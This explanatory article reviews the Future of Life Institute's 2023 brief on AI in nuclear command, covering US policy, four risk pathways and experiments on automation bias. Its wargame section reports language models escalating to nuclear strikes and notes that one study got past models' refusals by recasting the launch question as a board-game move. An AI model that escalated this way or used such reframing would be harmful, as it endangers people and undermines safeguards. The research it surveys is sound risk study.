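# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 Paper on AI and Nuclear Weapons: Keeping Humans in Nuclear Command

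## The 2023 paper and the nuclear command system it addresses

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), by Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein, is a seven-page policy brief on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect the risk of nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published it on 14 November 2023 and addressed it to the US federal government. Chaudhry and Klein argue that AI could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely in four ways, and that having a person make only the final decision is a weak safeguard. They want the United States to restrict AI in nuclear command and to require human control at each step towards a decision.

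FLI had drawn wide attention in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems. The November brief is also advocacy. Chaudhry and Klein report no experiments or interviews of their own, and their seven footnotes cite mainly commentary, journalism and FLI's own material, so checking their claims requires other people's work.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, communication links, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The network has to meet two competing demands, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work without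 that order. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, treats this "always/never rule" as the foundation of the system.

The sequence begins with early warning, the part of NC3 that detects possible missile launches and assesses whether they are real. Infrared satellites would probably detect a ballistic missile attack first. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest flight paths, which run over the pole. Officers check whether independent kinds of sensor agree, because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind is unlikely to cause the same false reading in another.

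If the signals appear credible after checking, commanders hold a series of secure conference calls. Hays describes a first conference to assess the warning, a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate a response, and a last one to oversee sending the orders. The calls connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command centre at the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. A false alarm should be caught early in this series, as happened in 1979, when a training tape set off a warning at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, and officers went no further than a threat assessment conference.

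The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains in its note on launch authority that the president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must obey a lawful order, and doubts about its legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The president can also order the use of nuclear weapons before an adversary has used them, because the United States has never adopted a "no first use" pledge. The human check at the top of the system is therefore one person's judgement, which depends on what the rest of the system reports.

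A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president carries the "biscuit", a card with codes that prove the president's identity to officers at the Pentagon. Once the president chooses a plan, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the choice into emergency action messages, short encrypted codes that go out over several radio and satellite links at once. Submerged submarines receive them on very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. Launch crews check each message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act independently before a weapon can fire. Bombers can turn back after that, but nobody can disable a land-based missile once it has launched.

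The time available depends on where the attack starts. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to the coast perhaps half that. If the United States wants to fire before the attack damages its weapons or command network, it has to complete every step from detection to launch in that time. By some analysts' estimates, that leaves the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose one. An attack from a nearby submarine would presumably leave even less time.

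These figures describe the worst case, launch on warning, in which a country launches a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before it lands. (Official documents often call this "launch under attack", though Hays keeps that phrase for a launch after the first detonations.) The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of nuclear policy, says that the United States keeps this option but relies instead on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Officials expected time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. Critics of prompt launch reply that the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one would have started a nuclear war. Defenders answer that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal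 as an all-out attack. How much weight Chaudhry and Klein's worries about speed deserve depends partly on which side is right.

### Where AI could enter

AI could be used at almost any point in this chain. In early warning, software can combine readings from many sensors and filter out false alarms. In intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the work of finding and tracking an adversary's forces, it can search images for mobile missile launchers. Planners could use it to draft strike options. In communications, Hays expects the next generation of military satellites to be a step toward automated fault detection and links that adapt to interference. Software could also perform the launch step itself. Much of what people discuss is more limited and is called decision support, meaning software that sorts information, makes predictions or proposes options for a person who then decides.

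Some of this is decades old. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that missile early warning already relies on rule-based software. Engineers specify the conditions that count as a launch, the program checks sensor readings against them, and a human operator validates the result. Such a program is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace how it got there.

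A machine-learning program instead draws its own patterns from a body of examples. In deep learning, the branch behind most recent progress, those patterns sit in many layers of numerical weights that people cannot easily read. Large language models are deep-learning systems that developers train on huge quantities of text. They can answer open questions fluently, but their answers can be wrong. Nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can verify. In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner described the AI in NC3 as still mostly narrow, used for tasks such as detection, translation and predicting equipment failures. NORAD's Pathfinder, for instance, combines data from more than 300 sensors that operators once had to view in separate systems.

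Chaudhry and Klein refer to "AI systems" throughout and seldom specify which kind. Their objections about scarce training data and conclusions that nobody can explain apply to machine learning, but have little force against a rule-based launch detector that engineers can inspect line by line.

Officials usually respond to concerns about AI by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a system can carry out a given step, usually the last one. Chaudhry and Klein distrust this promise because of automation bias (which they call "machine bias"), the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They also fear artificial escalation, FLI's term for a conflict that grows because rival states' AI systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Their standard is meaningful human control, in which people understand and direct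 each step towards a decision rather than merely approve its result. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, and others used it more narrowly in 2023.

### From a film to a policy paper

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first put the argument to the public as fiction, in the short film *Artificial Escalation*, released on 17 July 2023. In FLI's summary of the plot, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders find that a new AI operating system has sped everything up, leaving them little time to understand a crisis, let alone stop it. FLI also published a written backstory with notes on the real events and research behind it, which may make the fictional plot plausible.

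*Artificial Escalation* (2023), an opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that accompanied the film, contains an early version of the paper's central claim: "Simply having a human in the loop is not enough". The danger it describes comes from people who willingly hand over control and still believe they have it, not from a rogue machine or a malicious user. The piece also quotes a proposal from some experts for an AI-based system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces", so FLI was arguing against a position that some experts held, though the proposal was far from official policy.

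The Future of Life Institute published a primer the same month, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023). It reviews other people's work, chiefly reports from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and according to a note on its first page, it does not reflect FLI's policy positions. The November paper does state those positions. It keeps the primer's proposals for no first use, better crisis hotlines and support for two nuclear treaties, along with much of its research agenda, and adds human control of conventional weapons and standards for military purchasing. It leaves out two of the primer's ideas, lowering the alert status of nuclear forces and requiring that no launch decision rest on a single source of information. Both omissions are a little odd given the paper's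 focus on haste and false alarms.

The paper, by Chaudhry and Klein, is part of a set. FLI's page for it directs readers to the institute's work on AI and cybersecurity and on AI and biological weapons, and a footnote refers readers to the cybersecurity brief for a fuller account of cyberattacks.

### US policy in November 2023

The United States already had a policy on human involvement in nuclear launch when Chaudhry and Klein wrote. The Department of Defense had published its posture review on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In it, the department promised to keep a person in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" means that the promise covers the warnings and advice that reach the president as well as the launch order.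 But the department did not say what the person in the loop must understand or be able to challenge, and a later administration could drop the promise without asking Congress. The department also undertook to commission an independent review of the safety of nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems, which Congress had ordered in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy.

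A second policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons more generally. Better known as Directive 3000.09, it took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Designers of both must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons, except certain defensive and non-lethal ones, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

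Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the first version of the directive, compared the two versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He found that the phrase about human judgment was unchanged but the testing requirement was weaker. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended, and now they had to "provide sufficient confidence" that it would. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wrote in July 2026 that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For nuclear command, the directive's scope matters more than its definitions, because it does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as software that reads radar data or prepares a briefing for the president.

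Congress also had a bill before it. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. Tech Policy Press names its sponsors as Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican. LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023) dates the House version to 26 April 2023 and the Senate version to 1 May. Congress did not pass the bill, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

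The bill's sponsors defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. FLI's primer used nearly the same elements. Neither definition covers the evidence a person acts on. Suppose an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack, and the president believed it, picked a war plan and ordered a strike. The bill would not have forbidden the strike, because a human would have chosen the targets, the time and the manner. Chaudhry and Klein's wider standard is meant to cover that case.

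### The four risks and six recommendations

Chaudhry and Klein name four sources of risk:

1. the use of AI within nuclear command and control
2. AI-assisted ISR that makes states fear for their hidden or mobile nuclear forces
3. AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear arsenals and command systems
4. AI-generated disinformation that leaders mistake for signs of an attack

Besides a closing call for audits and licences for advanced civilian AI, they ask the US government to:

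1. limit AI in NC3 and set criteria for meaningful human control
2. require such control by law for any potentially lethal use of conventional weapons
3. renounce the first use of nuclear weapons and expand crisis hotlines
4. lead international work on standards and support the nuclear treaties
5. adopt strict procurement standards for military AI
6. fund research on managing the risks of AI in NC3

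## Four ways the paper says AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

Chaudhry and Klein cover all four risks in about two pages, which leaves little room to show how one event would lead to the next. For each risk, good evidence supports some of the steps, but they assume others.

### False warnings and too little time to check them

The paper's case against AI inside NC3 starts with the lack of training data. Machine learning depends on examples, but the only two nuclear attacks in war were both in 1945 and from aircraft, so engineers would have to train the system largely on simulations. A simulation contains only the circumstances its designers thought of, and an unusual but harmless event they left out might lead the system to report an attack with high confidence. An officer inclined to trust the machine would pass the report up, and the president would have minutes to decide whether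 to believe it.

Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, disputes this premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an FLI-funded report from the Federation of American Scientists. Past missile launches have already given American early-warning systems plenty of real infrared and radar data. Long accepts that AI could raise a false alarm, but he thinks the risk is modest compared with that of the semi-automated system already in use, though he gives no figures.

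Long seems to be right about detection, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki are not the relevant examples for teaching software to recognise a rocket. Data are scarce, however, for judging what a launch means and how to respond. Su, Wan and colleagues make this narrower point in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. History offers few nuclear crises to learn from, so developers who want software to advise on one have to fall back on large language models, whose training text mostly describes such crises second-hand.

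The rarity of attacks also limits what testing can establish. As an invented example, suppose a warning system examines 1,000 launches and other heat sources a year and wrongly labels one in 10,000 as an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If real attacks came once in a thousand years, there would be about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. Engineers can estimate the false alarm rate from harmless launches, at least for the kinds of event they have already seen, but they have no comparable way to measure how often the system would miss a real attack.

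Chaudhry and Klein add that nobody can trace how an advanced AI system reaches its conclusions, and that missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to verify those conclusions independently. The first claim is well supported for deep learning. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar quoted by Su and colleagues, also worries that opaque software in nuclear control systems would leave people doubting its decisions in an emergency. But Chaudhry and Klein assume that checking a conclusion requires following the reasoning behind it, when officers can compare a satellite warning with a radar reading without knowing how the satellite's software works.

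That defence weakens if AI has already shaped both readings, or has merged them before an officer sees either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lieutenant General Shanahan (2025) warns that errors could spread through connected systems, and that leaders may not know AI has influenced their picture of events. Many outside networks also feed into NC3. The verification argument is strongest against software that recommends a response, because no second instrument can measure whether a recommendation is right.

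Leaders can have much less time than in the American case. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could audit an AI system's reasoning in that time, though people would have little time to deliberate either. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI. They also note that faster detection could give leaders more time to respond, which is the best argument for using AI.

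### Artificial escalation

The third part of the NC3 risk concerns how two such systems would interact. If one state adopts AI to decide faster, its rival expects decisions at machine speed, fears being left behind, and lets its officers rely more on their own system. The first state sees this and does the same. Each system then reacts to moves the other produced, so one side's precaution becomes evidence of hostile intent to the other. People keep formal authority but have less and less time to use it, and striking first begins to look safer than waiting.

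The pressure for speed is evident in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which treats military adoption as a race, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A participant at the roundtable behind the federation's report objected that delay can calm a crisis, because human diplomatic channels slow everyone down.

It is still an assumption that officers would defer to machines because they expect their adversaries to do so. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Five months later, the roundtable participants took it for granted that some NC3 components already contain AI, so the disagreement may be partly about the word "directly". No one has observed two AI-assisted nuclear commands in a crisis. Researchers have instead had language models play war games, which tests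 a later step, what happens once AI systems respond to each other.

### War games between language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early set of simulated wargames in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Five models each played three starting scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 games. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

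Every model escalated at the start, and no model's escalation score fell significantly over the game. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In that scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none. Strikes made up about 7% of actions for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

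In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. But if so short an instruction can halve a model's escalation, a different one could presumably increase it.

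Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found something similar with much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made a move more severe than the player had chosen, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

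At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited battlefield strikes, in 95% of the games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2 to that level. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model picked any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender.

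The result most relevant to Chaudhry and Klein's argument is that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its games without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario. Even so, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may behave differently under the pressure of a nuclear crisis.

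The 95% figure deserves less weight because Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap in force, and a large enough territorial lead wins the game. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark built on a two-player strategy game, illustrates how much rules can matter. All 18 matches under its early rules ended in nuclear victory, compared with 28 of 36 under later rules, which made conventional conquest easier.

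Results differ when the models aren't playing for a score. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models written scenarios and asked each to recommend one of several fixed options. Each model answered the full test of 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers across all models. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

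The gap between this and Payne's result arises partly because Jensen's team counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, opponents and rules.

More worrying, the models' answers in the benchmark were inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% of answers when North Korea sought advice and 10% when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect real doctrine.

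Wording with no strategic content can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to win a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and retaliation was impossible. With neither side ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. That presentation is a reason not to treat the launch rates as forecasts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in 3,604 simulated games about Greenland that did not involve nuclear weapons. Coercive framing increased escalation in all eight models.

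Fewer studies compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared model-simulated teams with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. A model's moves did not change significantly when it was told that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", so it poorly represented the range of people who might work in a command centre.

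The games give good reason to distrust a language model's advice in a crisis, since a deadline, a change of language or a second attempt can alter it. But we can't use them to estimate the chance of nuclear war, because the models in Payne's games had full authority from the first turn, while a real command has trained officers, independent sensors and a president who may refuse. The games also don't test whether humans would defer to AI under pressure to decide faster than an opponent, which is the distinctive step in artificial escalation. Payne's players move simultaneously, so neither gains by deciding faster, and no human has to choose whether to defer. Testing that step would require human commanders with AI advisers, a running clock and an opponent who might be quicker.

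### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

The second risk is that AI could help a state find its enemy's nuclear missiles, even if neither side uses AI in nuclear command. A state keeps some of its missiles on trucks or submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack. If AI helps the enemy search satellite images and other sensor data faster, the state may begin to doubt that its forces would survive. It might then build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning, or fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its missiles.

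A state only has to believe that its hidden missiles can be tracked for this chain to start, because it cannot check what its enemy knows. An enemy that could track them would have good reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would prompt countermeasures, and one that could not might still welcome the suspicion. A cautious state therefore plans as if its missiles can be found.

It is less clear whether AI can do the tracking. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Long says that US analysts already use machine learning for the first pass over satellite images, because there are too many for people to examine. But after recognising a launcher in an image, an attacker must follow it as it moves or hides, and then destroy it and nearly all the others at about the same time. If the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and those chances were independent, it would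 have only an 8% chance of destroying them all, and two or three would survive on average. The same odds would give much less protection to a country with one submarine on patrol. A worried state might therefore respond by building more launchers.

Assessments from the nuclear-armed states are mostly about the future. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, in which Christenson warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors threaten US missile submarines. Christenson proposed mobile land-based missiles as a supplement. Yet Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua University had written in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared for their own mobile missiles, because tracking technology would threaten them "once it reaches maturity". Each side seems more confident that the other's sensors will work than that its own weapons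 can stay hidden. Shanahan also treats reliable tracking as a possibility, one that would be destabilising.

There is therefore good evidence of the fear but not of the capability. There is some evidence for the next step, an arms build-up. Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads to separate targets, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. US officials also see China's new missile silos as a sign that it may be moving towards launch on warning, though Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to that shift. The claim that a state would use its weapons early rather than lose them follows from deterrence theory, and no actual case supports it.

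### Cyberattack and data poisoning

For the third risk, Chaudhry and Klein describe several ways attackers could compromise nuclear command systems. Attackers could use AI to find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, or to write convincing messages that trick or blackmail people in nuclear command. If NC3 contained AI, attackers could also tamper with the AI's training data (data poisoning). A failure in one networked system might then spread to others.

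The technical premise is sound. The Federation of American Scientists lists finding software vulnerabilities among the uses of AI that governments should try first, because it helps defenders repair their systems. Attackers can use the same ability, and the advantage goes to whoever finds and acts on a flaw first. Shanahan adds that AI agents, which can work across networks with little supervision, may be hard to predict or control.

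Breaking into nuclear command is a larger step than breaking into ordinary company networks, and Chaudhry and Klein do not explain how an attacker would do it. Nuclear systems are often specialised, and some have no connection to outside networks, so success against company networks is only weak evidence that an attacker could breach them. That isolation may not last, since the Federation of American Scientists notes proposals to include commercial systems in the next generation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

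An attacker could poison a detector's training data years before a crisis, so that it misses a certain kind of missile or classifies a harmless event as a launch, without having to break in during the crisis itself. Su and colleagues observe that the opacity of such systems would make the fault hard to notice. This argument is stronger than the general one about hackers, but it applies only where a state has put machine learning into the system.

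A cyberattack could also cause escalation without changing any warning. If officers found an intruder in a command network during a crisis, they might not know whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable their forces before a strike. Under time pressure, they could reasonably assume that a strike was coming.

### Fabricated evidence in a crisis

The last risk is that a convincing fake, such as a recording in which a leader orders a nuclear attack, reaches the other side's leaders when they have no time to authenticate it. Chaudhry and Klein fear that these leaders would "default to a nuclear response". AI can certainly produce the recording, but the claim that it could lead to a launch is the weakest in the paper. Early-warning officers look for heat and radar signals, which a fake recording would not create. If no missile is in flight, leaders also have more than a few minutes to check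 whether the recording is real.

Shanahan describes a more plausible route. Fake statements attributed to political or military leaders, or disinformation written by language models, could distort public opinion, internal military messages and the indicators that analysts watch for signs of attack. This would make leaders more suspicious before any sensor raised an alarm. An ambiguous missile would be more dangerous as a result, especially where leaders have as little time to decide as Pakistan's had in May 2025.

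AI in early warning could shorten this route. Long sees one benefit of AI in its potential to quickly combine sensor data with intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness or patrols. That intelligence can include images and intercepted messages, which are much easier to forge than the heat of a rocket engine. A system that took them into account could treat a false report of preparations as a reason to believe a doubtful radar signal.

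## How much of nuclear command AI should do, and whether people can check it

Almost nobody proposes letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. People disagree about how much of the work leading up to that decision AI should do, and about how many of its mistakes a human reviewer would catch.

### Four views of AI's place in nuclear command

Chaudhry and Klein want the United States to prohibit AI in the riskiest areas of military decision-making, or allow it only under "extremely stringent constraints". In NC3, they would use as little advanced AI as possible wherever something safer can do the job, and apply their standard of meaningful human control to any AI that remains. They do not propose a total ban, and they presumably expect some AI in nuclear command, since they ask for research that would encourage transparent, well-tested decision-support systems. The Future of Life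 Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) likewise includes principles for using AI in NC3.

US Strategic Command is more willing to use AI. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. Chaudhry and Klein see that acceleration as a danger, though it would give the president more time to think if commanders didn't use the time saved to act sooner.

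Many analysts share Strategic Command's general view, though they differ on which uses are worth the risk. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, identified 99 American NC3 systems from public sources. After interviewing specialists, they judged about 39% of them plausible candidates for deep learning. They estimated that the whole network contains more than 93 candidates by assuming that the same share applies to the systems they couldn't identify. None of the designers they spoke to planned to install deep learning. Chaudhry and Klein cite this article for the claim that defence agencies have considered AI for nuclear decision-making, but the candidates it names are all communications equipment, such as submarine radio rooms and satellite links.

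Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also see some of the clearest benefits of AI in communications. Software could detect intruders in a network and route messages around damaged links. A state that trusts its orders to get through has less reason to escalate quickly when someone attacks its network, so they consider this use likely to be stabilising.

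They are more divided about early warning. With today's satellites and radars, AI could give leaders more time and help officers distinguish missiles from decoys or natural events. With new sensors that can also spot mobile missiles, it could add to states' fears that their hidden forces are vulnerable. Hruby and Miller also rate decision support as relatively low-risk. That judgement looks weaker now that researchers have seen language models' nuclear advice vary from one run to the next.

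Some analysts still want AI in planning. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* calls for the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that staffs could examine millions of scenarios instead of a handful. On this view, the software shows human planners the paths a war could take but does not predict which one it will take. Planners could do much of this work in peacetime, with months to check the results, which makes it safer than asking a model for advice during an attack.

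Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in a 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". They argued that Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time American leaders had to detect a launch, choose a response and order it, and that the United States should therefore build an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". FLI's 2023 opinion piece quoted this proposal. The case for such a system rests on deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop Again* that an enemy might hope to destroy a country's command network before anyone can order retaliation, and that an automated system would remove that hope.

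Reiner and Wehsener reply that gaps in American NC3 need attention but do not require a dead hand. By their account, even Perimeter, the Soviet system known by that name, kept people involved. The United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but never connected them to an automatic trigger because it feared accidents. Hruby and Miller call automated retaliation "highly risky" and advise against it.

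Lowther and McGiffin's premise is also weaker than it looks. American policy already relies on second-strike capability, so more robust communications with the forces that survive an attack would address the same threat with less risk.

The argument is stronger for a country that would have few weapons left after a first strike. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought most nuclear-armed states were unlikely to automate much further, but made an exception for a state that fears for its ability to retaliate. This exception is a reason to doubt the claim in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that leaders would never consider letting AI decide on a launch.

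Shanahan thinks the launch decision gets too much attention. People understand the danger of automated launch well and can fairly easily forbid it. He worries more about software far from the launch order, such as models that identify objects in drone footage or language models that help a staff officer frame a problem. Each may slightly alter the assessment that eventually reaches the president. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) similarly feared that AI might reduce human error yet raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

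If Shanahan is right, keeping AI out of NC3 would leave much of the danger in place, because the intelligence report that shapes a president's view may come from an office outside NC3. Chaudhry and Klein call for control at every step, which could cover that office, but they do not say where the steps begin.

### AI in American nuclear command by 2026

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp wrote that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They noted that some nuclear work continued, such as cybersecurity for NC3. That work and NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges sensor data, suggest that AI has entered the periphery of American nuclear command, though secrecy makes any public account incomplete.

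Conventional forces have adopted AI much faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets. With it, 20 soldiers at a US Army corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

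These conventional systems will be connected to nuclear command. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 and the Pentagon's planned network for conventional forces would have to inform each other. Hruby and Miller note that observers widely expect that network to use AI. So Shanahan's concern fits the way AI is being adopted better than the fear of an automated launch does.

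Officials also disagree about how people should be involved before the launch decision. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led Northern Command, argued for having people "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" for missile detection. The software would run on its own while a person supervised. This is faster, but the person has to notice any mistake and step in.

### Do people overrule a machine that is wrong?

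Chaudhry and Klein write that if an AI system reported a nuclear launch, people would be unlikely to oppose it "regardless of its validity". They attribute this to "studies", but their footnote cites a 2021 BBC feature on why people trust machines too much. Experiments since then support a weaker claim.

The largest study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), is a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden image of an aircraft and had to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

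People who knew the least about AI changed their answers 20% of the time after getting its advice. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. People seem to trust AI more when they learn a little about it, then less as they learn more.

These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure error. They also include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and gave no reason to change it. With two possible answers and random advice, the two should agree in about half the rounds. So when the AI disagreed, people may have changed their answers in as many as 32% to 50% of cases.

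Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer from the image, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the comparison group did so 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures are adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

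Both figures probably understate how persuasive the machine was. Judging by the number of rounds counted, they seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong, and whom bad advice could not mislead. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice changed a correct answer about 11% of the time among cadets and 35% among the public. By this rough estimate, even the public usually kept a correct answer when the machine contradicted it.

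The comparison doesn't show that training made the difference, because people choose to attend West Point, the public took the survey three years earlier, and cadets were better at the task to begin with. The cadets paid more attention to evidence about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested. In a warning centre, that habit could help or harm, depending on whether the testing covered the kind of event on the screen.

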